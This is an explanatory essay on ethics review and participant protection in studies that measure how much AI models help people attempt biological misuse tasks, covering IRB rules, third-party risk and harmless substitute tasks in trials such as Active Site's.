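# Ethics Review and Participant Protection in Studies of AI-Assisted Misuse

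## What uplift studies ask of participants and who reviews them

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance. Researchers recruit volunteers, divide them into two groups, usually at random, and give both groups the same work. One group, the AI arm, gets the AI system, while the control arm usually gets only the ordinary internet. The difference between their results is called the uplift, though some studies find none.

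Many uplift studies concern everyday work such as programming or customer service, but participants in misuse uplift studies attempt tasks related to causing serious harm, usually in biology. The results help governments and AI companies judge whether a model would help someone with bad intentions. These studies can harm participants, and they can also make other people slightly less safe, because a participant may learn something dangerous. Ethics committees have long experience of protecting participants, but much less of protecting other people from what participants might do with that knowledge.

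The field is young and fairly small. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025, covering 16 separate studies. Six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven aimed, at least in part, to find out whether AI could enable worst-case misuse by an attacker. These two groups may differ, since some misuse studies concern hacking. All but one of the 16 were randomised controlled trials (RCTs), and they ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The sample does not cover the whole field. The interviewers found many of their experts through referrals from other experts, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

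### Written tasks and laboratory tasks

In written misuse studies, participants draft plans or answer questions at a computer. An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), where LLM stands for large language model. OpenAI worked with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific and recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Each person had five hours to complete five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, access to the model added 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses this study alongside an exercise by RAND, an American research institute, which found no significant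 difference in viability between attack plans written with and without a model.

Later models did better on questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several leading 2025 models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

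Hands-on uplift studies take place in a laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had done such work before, to make bacteria produce a harmless precursor of insulin. Four of the five people with AI succeeded within two attempts, as did three of the five without it, but ten people are far too few to show whether AI helped. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The materials were low-hazard, but the tasks together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus. In the AI arm, 5.2 per cent finished the core sequence, compared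 with 6.6 per cent in the control arm.

Putting the questions directly to the model, as benchmark tests do, would be cheaper than recruiting people. OpenAI also tested people because a person can reword a request, correct the model's mistakes and follow up, and so may get further with the model than the model would alone. On most of Zhang and colleagues' problem sets, however, the best model working alone beat novices who were using models. The mismatch was wider in the laboratory, where models that score very well on written virology tests did not significantly raise completion in Hong and colleagues' trial, and participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Testing the model alone can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a person can do with its help, and it cannot measure how well a beginner can do the physical work. One expert interviewed by Paskov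 and colleagues suggested using AI agents as participants in pilot runs, but Paskov and colleagues would use them only alongside people.

Researchers cannot recruit actual attackers, so they use students, professionals and domain experts as stand-ins. Paskov and colleagues point out that these participants have different motives and constraints from an attacker. The arrangement is odd from an ethics committee's point of view because well-meaning people are asked to act as a dangerous person would, and the results are most alarming when they succeed.

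Participants in the control group play the same role. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network and let its members read discussion forums but not post, but they still spent eight weeks working on the same techniques.

### Three kinds of harm

Uplift studies can expose participants to injury, distress, legal trouble and loss of privacy. Injury is mainly a risk in laboratory studies. Romero-Severson and colleagues make safety their first criterion for choosing a procedure: it should use no hazardous material, and no likely mistake by a beginner should be able to create any. Distress is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues found more frustration in the notes of people using AI, while Hong and colleagues found similar levels in both arms, but frustration with the work is weak evidence of how it feels to spend hours thinking about mass death. Legal and privacy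 risks are linked, because researchers who run planning studies keep records of participants' searches, which would look very bad to an employer or police officer who did not know the context. OpenAI saved participants' queries to the model and tracked the websites they searched. Hong and colleagues used commercial monitoring software to log applications, documents and screen time.

Third-party risk is the risk that a study creates for people who are not in it. The main worry is that a participant will later misuse what he or she learned. OpenAI acknowledged that each repetition of its evaluation would create a new group of people with more information about biological threats, and that studies by other developers would add to the number. Model safeguards may do little to reduce this risk. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of the AI users gave no indication in their written notes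 of difficulty getting past the safeguards, although this is a rough measure. The risk also depends on what participants learn, and a written plan for a weapon would be more dangerous than an ordinary laboratory skill. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 68.8 per cent of the AI arm and 55.3 per cent of the control arm succeeded at growing human cells, so most people in each arm left with a new skill. Universities teach that skill every year, and the added danger from it alone must be slight.

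A study's answers, transcripts of conversations with the model, scoring guides and published findings can do harm without any participant's help. OpenAI withheld its full list of tasks and its scoring guides for this reason. Even the result alone has some effect, because readers learn from it that a barrier has fallen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this about their own paper. They left out operational detail but chose to publish, arguing that silence would hold back training, access controls and regulation.

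### The reviewing bodies and their terms

An institutional review board (IRB) is the US committee that must approve covered research on people; elsewhere, the equivalent is a research ethics committee. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), approval means the board has reviewed the research and determined that it may proceed within the limits set by the board, the institution and federal requirements. IRBs operate under the Common Rule, which protects people in research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Romero-Severson and colleagues, whose own study went through the Los Alamos human-subjects board, note that the law may not require formal review of research without federal funding, but they recommend seeking it anyway for legitimacy.

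How closely a board reviews a study depends on whether the study exceeds minimal risk. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 28. Judicial Administration § 28.46.102 Definitions* (2025) defines risk as minimal if the harm or discomfort that researchers anticipate is no more probable and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) allows an expedited procedure for certain kinds of minimal-risk research, without a meeting of the full board.

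Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study after the researchers have explained what it involves, what could go wrong and how to leave. Hong and colleagues, for example, told recruits that they could withdraw without penalty and would still be paid for the time they had already spent.

An institutional biosafety committee reviews the physical safety of laboratory work with biological materials. Dual-use review looks for legitimate research whose knowledge, methods or products someone could also use to cause harm. The US policy that OpenAI's participants studied in their training listed seven kinds of experimental effect that called for dual-use review.

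An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads or someone learns it. OpenAI used the term for harms that arise when certain knowledge spreads widely. In an uplift study, the knowledge may not need to spread widely to cause harm, because one participant with bad intentions would be enough.

### One protocol from submission to close-out

A hypothetical American nonprofit has a foundation grant and no federal money. It plans to recruit 120 students who have never worked in a laboratory and to give half of them AI models with the safety filters off, as Hong and colleagues did. For seven weeks the students will practise laboratory techniques on low-hazard materials. In the eighth week they will answer planning questions about a dangerous pathogen in writing, and experts will score their answers.

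The protocol goes first to an IRB. Federal law may not require the nonprofit to submit it, so the nonprofit pays a commercial board, the type that approved Hong and colleagues' trial. The members read the advertisement, the consent form, the pay schedule and the data-handling plan. They ask what happens if a student spills something, who will see the monitoring logs, and whether a bonus for finishing might keep a frightened student in the room. They must also compare the study's risks with those of daily life. Seven weeks of laboratory work plainly exceed them. A week of reading and typing hardly does if the board considers only risks to the participant, even though that week involves the study's most dangerous content.

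The biosafety committee reviews the bench work. It checks the cells, equipment, training and waste to protect both students and neighbours from physical hazards. It has nothing to inspect in the eighth week, when no organism enters the room. Hong and colleagues thank an institutional biosafety committee in their acknowledgements but do not describe its part in the trial, so readers can learn little from their paper about how such a committee approaches an uplift study.

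If the nonprofit has any dual-use review, the reviewers will ask whether the experiments could yield a dangerous organism, method or result. Given these materials, they will probably conclude that the experiments could not. But a student can assemble known facts into a workable plan without discovering anything new, and reviewers looking for hazardous experiments can easily miss what the student has learned.

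Once the board is satisfied that consent is free, the nonprofit's own staff recruit participants and decide whether to trust a particular applicant with the eighth week. Screening varies a good deal between studies. OpenAI, whose tasks dealt with real threats, required every participant to pass a criminal background check. Hong and colleagues, whose tasks did not, list entry criteria of age, availability, English, inexperience and willingness to follow the rules.

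Suppose that in the eighth week, staff find questions in one student's log that go well beyond the assignment. They can send the student home and report the matter to the IRB, but neither they nor the board can determine whether the student was curious or dangerous.

When the study ends, the staff debrief the students, explaining what it was about and reminding them of any continuing duty of confidentiality. They also remove names from the data. This protects the students' privacy but does not reduce the risk of misuse, because a stranger can use a transcript just as well without the names. An IRB that approves the data plan does so mainly to protect participants. In this imagined case, no outside body has to read the transcripts before the nonprofit stores or shares them, and none has to approve the paper.

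Hong and colleagues filled that gap voluntarily by convening an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended similar boards as a source of independent review of information hazards. Such boards are a sensible remedy, but a study has one only if its researchers choose to set it up.

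The last gap in oversight comes after the students go home. No one is responsible for checking, a year later, what any of the 120 did with what they learned. The IRB closes its file when the study ends, and under federal rules it should not consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge when it weighs risk. The biosafety committee's role ends with the lab work. Hong and colleagues last followed up with participants on the final day of study activities, which is reasonable for low-hazard tasks but would be much less so for the imagined eighth week.

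### Four views of what protection requires

Some hold that ordinary ethics review is enough, and that a competent board can handle these studies like other research on people, given proper consent and laboratory safety. Others would substitute a harmless task that requires similar skills, so that participants learn nothing dangerous. Those who think only realistic tasks produce trustworthy results would permit them if researchers select participants carefully and work under secure conditions. Some would focus on limiting exposure, with researchers teaching as little hazardous material as possible to as few people as possible in each study.

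## The view that ordinary ethics review is enough

On this view, ethics boards can review a misuse uplift study like any other experiment on volunteers. They already review drug trials, interviews about crime and studies in which researchers deliberately infect healthy people, so they should be able to review one in which participants spend a few weeks at a laboratory bench or a day reading grim material. Researchers more often act on this view than argue for it, by sending a protocol to a board and starting the study once the board approves it. The arguments for the view come mostly from older writing on research ethics, which was about vaccines and genetics rather than chatbots.

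### What a board provides

The main attraction of ordinary ethics review is its independence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are scientific, one with mainly nonscientific concerns, and one with no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may only supply information about the project, not take part in reviewing it. Unless the study qualifies for a quicker procedure, a majority of the board must meet, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. The board can demand changes, refuse approval, send an observer, and suspend a study that departs from its conditions. The institution's managers can stop a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has rejected. These rules are a real check on organisations that want a particular result, such as a company hoping for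 reassurance about its own model or a nonprofit hoping for alarming findings.

A board that knows little about viruses or language models can invite specialists to advise it, though they have no vote. It must give written reasons for a refusal and let the researcher respond, and its minutes must record the vote and summarise the disputed points. An informal panel of security experts, chosen by the people who run the study, has none of these duties.

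Defenders also want to keep the board's task narrow. When members decide whether a student might get hurt, they can rely on written criteria and decades of similar cases. They would have neither if they had to decide whether the world would be safer without the study. Two boards could easily reach opposite decisions on the same protocol, and a researcher whose study was refused would not know what to change. The federal advisory committee SACHRP acknowledged in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that researchers already fault boards for taking responsibility for everything ethical. This mission creep, as it is usually called, can distract a board from protecting participants.

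### The approval criteria applied to an uplift study

If the nonprofit in the earlier example had federal money for its eight-week study, the board would have to find that the study met seven criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations before approving it.

The researchers must minimise risks to subjects by using procedures that fit a sound research design and do not expose people to unnecessary risk. The board can therefore question some of the study's design. If 120 students are too few to detect a plausible effect, the board can object that they would all be taking risks for very little scientific benefit. It can also ask whether the final week needs a real pathogen, although strictly its grounds for asking would be the risk to the students.

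The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits for the subjects and the importance of the expected knowledge. The students may enjoy learning laboratory skills, but the risks must be justified almost entirely by the knowledge. The philosopher Daniel Hausman points out in *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007) that the regulation refers to the importance of knowledge, not its benefits, and that danger does not make knowledge less important. A finding that a model lets beginners do something terrible would therefore count in the study's favour as a valuable warning, while its value to an attacker would not count against the study.

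Selection must be equitable, so the board would check whether the pay draws in students who badly need money, and it could question entry rules that shut out whole groups. The researchers must obtain and document consent. Where appropriate, they must monitor the data to keep subjects safe. They must also protect privacy and confidentiality, which here means keeping the search logs secure. If some students are vulnerable to pressure, the study needs extra safeguards for them.

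A board that applied these criteria well would catch unsafe equipment, coercive pay, careless data handling and a design too weak to justify anyone's time. These are the failures most likely to hurt someone in any given study. But every criterion that mentions risk or safety refers to subjects, so a study can meet them all even if a student finishes the eighth week unhurt and fairly paid but newly able to plan serious harm to others.

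### When a study could avoid full review

Some research on people is exempt from most of the federal requirements. Researchers running a misuse study would probably seek the exemption for benign behavioural interventions, which covers studies of adults who agree in advance to take part and whose responses are spoken, written or recorded. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect on participants. The researchers must also have no reason to expect that it will offend or embarrass them. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under different noise conditions.

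Eight weeks of laboratory work could hardly qualify, if only because it is not brief, but a one-day written study might. Answering biology questions with a chatbot's help is much like solving puzzles. Planning a simulated attack is less like it, and a careful reviewer would hesitate to call it "harmless", but the conditions about lasting effects, offence and embarrassment concern only the people in the study.

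The exemption also has a privacy condition, which researchers can meet in three ways. They can show that disclosing the responses would not expose anyone to legal trouble or damage their reputation or job prospects, which would be difficult when the responses are attack plans. They can keep identifiable records and ask a board for a limited review, which covers only privacy and confidentiality. Or they can record the responses so that nobody can readily trace them to a person, in which case the exemption requires no board review. Anonymous records protect the students, but they also prevent staff who find an alarming answer from identifying who wrote it.

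A study that is not exempt may qualify for the expedited procedure for minimal-risk research. The chair, or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks, can approve the study, but only the full board can reject it. An approved study normally needs no yearly review.

Much therefore depends on whose risk counts. The definition of minimal risk refers to the harm or discomfort "anticipated in the research" without specifying who would suffer it. The comparison with daily life and routine examinations suggests the participant, and most readers would take it that way. SACHRP, however, applies the same threshold to outsiders, and recommends that boards review risks to them only when those risks are more than minimal. The nonprofit's eighth week is hard to judge by that standard, because the chance that any one student will misuse the material is surely tiny but the possible harm is enormous,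 and nobody has a reliable figure for either.

### The long-range effects clause

The criterion on risks and benefits ends with an instruction that a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the effects of research on public policy as an example. Without this limit, a board could block a sound study of prison sentences because its members disliked the laws that the results might encourage.

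It is much less clear whether the clause covers a participant who misuses what the study taught. On a broad reading it does, because the participant gained knowledge in the research and later caused harm by applying it. Elisa Hurley, executive director of PRIM&R, a professional body for research ethics staff, reads the clause broadly in *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022). She was writing about AI tools that researchers build, such as an algorithm that its makers said could recognise sexual orientation from faces. She argues that boards may count the promise of new knowledge as a benefit but may not count "unscrupulous or careless uses" of the tools as a risk, which she considers a problem. However, her examples involve outsiders who use the product of research, not participants who leave a study with a new skill.

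On a narrow reading, the clause covers only uses of the findings. Two sentences earlier, the same criterion mentions the knowledge that researchers may reasonably expect to result from the study, which must mean what the study contributes to science. The policy example also fits this reading, since governments act on published results. A student's new competence is an effect of what the researchers did to the student, not a finding. Hausman separates process-related risks, which do not depend on what a study finds, from outcome-related risks, which do. Misuse by a participant is a process-related risk because it could happen even if the study found no uplift or the nonprofit immediately destroyed its data.

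SACHRP's guidance gives some support to both readings. The committee treats the clause as a boundary and proposes that boards look at causal proximity, meaning how directly a harm stems from the research. If a volunteer in an infection study infects a relative, the harm is direct. If the relative then has a rare reaction to an unusual treatment, that harm is remote. SACHRP also regards a harm as remote when it depends on a chain of events, even if people could foresee it. Harm from misuse of the eighth week's material would depend on a long chain, since a student would have to form the intention, find supplies, escape notice and succeed in the laboratory.

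Yet SACHRP also discusses volunteers in HIV-prevention trials who overestimate their protection, take more sexual risks and so endanger their partners. It accepts that a board may consider this danger and ask for better counselling. A board can therefore consider some harms that result from a participant's own free choices. The comparison with AI misuse is imperfect, because the HIV volunteer is careless rather than malicious and the harm follows much sooner.

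The narrow reading fits the wording better, but adopting it would only lift a prohibition. The approval criteria would still mention only risks to subjects, so boards could ignore possible misuse without breaking any rule, and any that took it seriously would be relying on their own ethical judgement. SACHRP, an advisory committee, thinks boards should exercise that judgement, but its recommendations are not binding.

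The reporting rule does cover people other than subjects, since boards must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others". An alarming search log might qualify, unless the researchers had anticipated it. But the report would come after the student had learned the material. The board's power to suspend a study over unexpected serious harm is narrower, because the Code of Federal Regulations refers only to harm to subjects.

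### Whether boards should weigh third-party risk

For about two decades, bioethicists have debated how research affects people outside the study, focusing mostly on infections, genes and pesticides. The US government recognised such people earlier, after the Tuskegee study, in which public health researchers left men with syphilis untreated. According to SACHRP, from 1975 the government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result.

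David Resnik and Richard Sharp argued in 2006 that boards should address third-party risks because everyone has a general duty to avoid doing harm, but that boards should ignore people whom the research does not directly affect. Kimmelman (2020), in *Why IRBs should protect bystanders in human research*, also holds that bystanders are entitled to protection. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018), in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, considered the question on an expert panel about a trial that would deliberately infect volunteers, and concluded that existing regulation and oversight deal with it poorly. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* adds a practical condition, that researchers and boards should address such risks when they can identify and prevent them. In an uplift study they can easily identify the risk of misuse, but preventing it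 is harder.

The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) held a workshop on research risks to third parties, which it summarised in its *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021). Nir Eyal, a bioethicist who moderated one session, noted that some people might give outsiders even more protection than participants. According to the agenda, no regulation required anyone to protect third parties, and there was no accepted structure for doing so. The organisers left out third parties whose risks arise from the knowledge gained through research. That was a sensible way to keep the day manageable, but it excluded the risks most similar to those of an uplift study.

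Hausman thinks boards are the wrong bodies to protect outsiders. He argues that whether to run a risk that could fall on anybody is a matter of public policy, and that boards do not make policy. They have no formal means of coordinating their decisions or of referring a general question to a legislature. This objection is fairly strong for uplift studies. If one board rejects the nonprofit's eighth week and another accepts it, nobody has the job of deciding which was right, and the next applicant will go to the more lenient board.

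He also points out that research on plants, animals or nanotechnology can endanger the public, so it makes little sense to guard against such dangers only when a study involves volunteers. This is a good argument about hazardous questions and published results, which would be just as dangerous if researchers had tested the model without participants. It is weak when applied to misuse by participants, because only a study with participants can train them, and a board is already examining how the researchers recruit and teach them.

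The concern about divided loyalty is harder to answer. Protecting outsiders often burdens participants, for example with a background check, close monitoring or a lasting duty of silence. A board responsible for both groups might approve surveillance that it would otherwise have refused. Hausman adds that outsiders, unlike participants, usually do not consent to their risks, so they need different and probably stricter standards, which a board might fail to apply.

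Hausman does not conclude from this that ordinary review is enough. He writes that third parties seriously need protection, and he wants representative institutions to provide it. His argument supports a narrow board only as part of a larger system.

A case he describes from the University of Wisconsin shows how a narrow board can still act responsibly. Doctors wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient, hoping it would last until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the organ might have introduced a new infectious disease to humans. The board limited its review to the risks to the patient only after it received assurances that others knew about the danger to the public.

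An uplift study similarly imposes a very small chance of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it, but here the board may have nobody to alert. SACHRP would let boards rely on other committees with the right expertise and authority. It mentions radiation and biosafety committees, but neither deals with what a student learns at a computer. Ordinary review is therefore enough only if someone else addresses the risk that the board sets aside.

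Giving the whole task to boards also has practical drawbacks. The bioethicist Carolyn Riley Chapman told Kusterbeck, a trade journalist, that some research, especially data-centred research, may carry limited risk for individual participants but significant risk for groups and third parties. The risks of a written uplift study are similar. Chapman and her colleagues recommended large changes to boards to deal with harms to groups. In reply, *Looking Beyond the IRB* shares the concern but opposes those changes, arguing that boards are already overburdened and short of resources, and that other mechanisms within the research process would serve better. For an uplift study, one such mechanism might be a security review that the funder requires before releasing the money.

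### Studies that no board has to review

A review board, however good, cannot protect participants if it never receives the study protocol. An AI company that tests its model with its own money may fall outside the Common Rule, like the foundation-funded nonprofit, although state or local law may still impose duties. A company could also argue that a test meant only to guide the release of one model is not research under the federal definition, because it does not aim to produce generalizable knowledge.

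Government work can also fall outside the Common Rule. The Code of Federal Regulations excludes authorised operational activities in support of intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national security missions, and each agency determines which of its activities qualify. A test of whether a model would help a terrorist could fit that description. If it did, the agency could still submit the test to an ethics board, but the rule would not require it.

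Romero-Severson and colleagues argue for voluntary review in their discussion of participant safety. They call it a reasonable measure if laboratory uplift tests become part of a broader system for assessing AI risk. Their appeal to legitimacy is modest but sound, because governments and companies may act on the results and have more reason to trust a team that let outsiders examine its treatment of volunteers. Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim that a review board would prevent misuse.

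Voluntary review is also weaker than compulsory review. When the Common Rule applies, institutions must report serious breaches of a board's conditions to the funding agency and OHRP, and the agency can act on them. A privately funded team has no federal grant at risk if it ignores its board, though it may lose the board's approval and damage its reputation.

A commercial board, like the one Hong and colleagues used, may see many more protocols than a small institution's committee, and its members are less likely to be reviewing a colleague's work. But the applicant pays the board, so a board known for refusing uplift studies may lose business to a more lenient competitor. The federal conflict-of-interest rule for boards bars individual members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest, but it does not mention the board's own fee. This financial incentive does not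 show that the board in Hong and colleagues' trial did poor work. Funders could reduce the problem by choosing the board themselves or by asking to see any earlier refusals.

British arrangements leave a similar gap. National Health Service research ethics committees review studies that recruit the service's patients, and the law requires a committee's approval for certain kinds of research, such as trials of medicines. Universities have their own committees for most other research on people. A private company that pays healthy adults to answer questions at a computer may not need approval from either. Canada's national research policy has broader wording on third-party risk than the Common Rule. SACHRP quotes the policy's statement that risk may involve harm to "participants or others".

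Ethics review does not seem to be a major barrier to AI researchers who study people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about what holds back their research on people, and interviewed 17 of them. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated difficulty with ethics compliance as a barrier at 1.0 on average, well below lack of time (2.6) and lack of funding (2.3). Technical researchers rated it higher (1.6) than researchers in fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction (0.67). One interviewee complained that waiting for ethics approval can interrupt a project.

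The survey's findings are a less certain guide to misuse studies. The survey covered research on people in general, so most respondents were probably not thinking of volunteers who plan attacks. About 71 per cent worked or studied at universities, where researchers can usually find an ethics board, and only seven of the 93 respondents worked in industry.

Interviewees described a different obstacle in nonprofits and companies. Bo and colleagues report that these organisations often lack any formal system of ethics review, which impedes research on people, particularly when the risks are high. Getting access to ordinary review may be harder for them than passing it. One interviewee, a policy manager at a nonprofit, deals with this by funding fellowships for university students, who can do the research where an ethics board already exists.

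## The view that the task itself should be harmless

A research team chooses the task, although it cannot change the Common Rule and may have no security reviewer to consult. If participants never handle or learn anything dangerous, it matters little whether an ethics board is allowed to consider what they could later do with the knowledge. On this view, the nonprofit in the earlier example would keep its seven weeks of laboratory practice and either drop the eighth week or replace the dangerous pathogen in that week's questions with a harmless organism.

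If the task is harmless, most other safeguards become less important. The nonprofit would have little reason to check 120 students for criminal records, and a leaked transcript would contain questions about growing cells rather than a plan for an attack. The students would also be better off, since few people would find the work distressing and no employer would be alarmed by the related search history.

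The right to withdraw is also easier to honour when the task is harmless. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 of the 153 participants stopped early or missed too many sessions to count as completing the programme, and two of them left within 48 hours. If the work had involved a dangerous pathogen, some of these people would have left knowing part of a hazardous procedure, and staff might have been tempted to press them to stay.

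Harmless tasks also suit a field that must keep repeating its experiments. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes further in-depth trials, perhaps two a year. Repeating a harmless study would only give more people ordinary laboratory skills, unlike repeating OpenAI's evaluation.

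### Safe materials and disconnected tasks

Researchers can make laboratory work harmless by substituting a safe organism or product that needs much the same handling as a dangerous one. They can also disconnect the tasks, so that participants practise several steps of a worrying kind of procedure but cannot combine them into a complete procedure. Each task uses materials largely unrelated to those in the next, so a participant who finishes them all has a set of unrelated products.

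Safe materials prevent serious accidents and keep participants from learning the peculiarities of a dangerous organism. Disconnecting the tasks keeps participants from practising a whole procedure, including the difficult work of making the product of one step good enough for the next. With both precautions, participants can still learn general skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination, which they can use whatever the cells are for.

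Substituting a harmless task is harder in written studies than in laboratory ones. Handling a safe liquid is much the same as handling a dangerous one, but a question about a harmless organism may have a different answer from the same question about a pathogen. Questions about planning an attack have no obvious harmless version. If the nonprofit made its eighth week harmless, it would probably test general biological reasoning, which is worth testing but is not what the nonprofit set out to measure.

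### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues relied on safe materials alone. Their ten participants had about three days to introduce a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria, grow the bacteria and prepare a sample, which the laboratory then tested for the insulin precursor. Each day's work depended on the previous day's. A technician had already confirmed that the task worked with the supplied materials. The AI arm used OpenAI's o1 model.

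On the first attempt, three of the five people in the AI arm finished, compared with one of the five in the control arm. Most of the trouble came on the second day. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, so the AI arm's lead fell from two people to one. Staff also helped people who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt, so the totals are a poor measure of what a beginner could do alone. The arrangement was sensible for participants, since nobody had to struggle on in confusion.

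The pilot's more lasting contribution is its safety rule, which forbids both hazardous materials and tasks in which a beginner's likely mistake could create a hazard. Romero-Severson and colleagues give the example of harmless materials that become hazardous when combined. A task with such materials is unsafe even if the instructions never call for mixing them, because beginners make mistakes that the people writing the instructions don't foresee. They also want staff to observe participants at all times, both for safety and to collect data.

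The rule strictly limits accidents but doesn't restrict what participants learn. A participant could follow a safe procedure and leave with a skill that is useful for a more harmful one. Romero-Severson and colleagues in fact want the task to represent a procedure that a plausible attacker would use, and they describe their own task as a reasonable proxy for such procedures. They rank representativeness third among their criteria for a good task, after safety and the task's ability to separate the two arms.

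Romero-Severson and colleagues' bacterial task did not separate the arms well, because too many people in the control arm could do it. They suggest choosing a procedure that fits the threat in question and making it harder with time limits, missing ingredients or mislabelled samples, rather than searching at length for an ideal one. This helps the harmless-task view, because researchers can make a task more difficult without making it more dangerous. However, giving mislabelled samples to beginners in a laboratory would meet the safety rule only if every possible mix-up were harmless.

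### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues' trial is a much larger test of the same approach. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Over 39 sessions, each novice could spend up to 156 hours in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the second of four containment levels, which is meant for moderate-risk materials.

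There were five tasks. Participants first learned to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. They then had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and use human cells to produce a harmless virus. These three tasks formed the core sequence. In the last task, participants measured the amount of RNA in a sample.

Staff told participants what to achieve but left them to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, but they could not study the techniques at home or message anyone for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before randomisation. The AI arm then had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including new ones released during the trial.

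#### Safeguards

Advarra, a commercial IRB, approved the protocol and every amendment. Active Site reports in its own summary that an institutional biosafety committee also approved them. Participants took safety training online and in person before they started. Safety officers, whose role was to prevent accidents and not to teach, watched over them throughout.

The researchers describe the tasks as "chemically and biologically discontinuous". Staff supplied the DNA for the virus task, so participants did not need to use what they had assembled earlier, and the RNA in the last task was harmless and unrelated to the rest. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, and the bacteria and virus were of kinds that do not cause disease. Active Site adds that the virus cannot replicate by itself and is generally simpler to make than influenza.

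The separation was not complete. Participants had to show they could keep cells alive before trying to produce the virus. The tasks also resembled the steps of a real procedure, since otherwise the trial would have shown little about biological risk. Participants could not combine their products into something dangerous, but they practised related skills.

The AI models ran without safety filters, which might have blocked innocent questions about a harmless virus and so spoiled the comparison. But a harmless task does not limit what participants can ask. Anyone in the AI arm could have asked about matters the tasks didn't require, and the models might have answered. Staff tracked computer use, which could have helped them notice such questions.

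#### Who could take part

Participants had to be at least 18 and could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers also excluded anyone who could not complete the safety training or refused randomisation. The published criteria include no security screening.

In the summer of 2026, Active Site again recruited beginners for a similar project, to work with or without AI. Its *Summer Humanities Fellow* notice lists a degree or current enrolment, little laboratory experience and permission to work in the United States as requirements. Applicants for that position have an in-person interview and a welcome session. In the *Research Protocol Technician (non-biological STEM)* notice, the only step between application and offer is a 15-minute call. The notices mention an electronic check of each person's right to work, but no check on their intentions.

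Light screening of participants is one of the main practical benefits of using harmless tasks, provided that the tasks are as harmless as they look. Universities do not usually investigate the motives of students who enrol in a first laboratory course, and a study that teaches similar skills has no obvious reason to be stricter.

#### Results

| Task | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
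| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm completed the core sequence. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, although the one for growing cells comes close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell growing was wider (79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent) and significant. The AI arm also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average.

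Hong and colleagues found a more consistent pattern when they divided the tasks into smaller steps, with the AI arm doing better at 21 of the 22. After pooling the results, they estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and a slight reduction in success, but it makes a very large increase unlikely.

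The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on the core sequence. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent in the control arm and 40.4 per cent in the AI arm. Given the low rate they saw in the control arm, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The work was hard even with harmless materials, so studies that use substitute tasks may need many more participants or more time, and both would increase the training they provide.

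### Whether the skills transfer

Researchers can learn about dangerous work from a harmless task only if the two need similar skills. But if they do, practising the harmless task may also make someone better at the dangerous work. This is the main difficulty for the view, and no choice of materials completely removes it.

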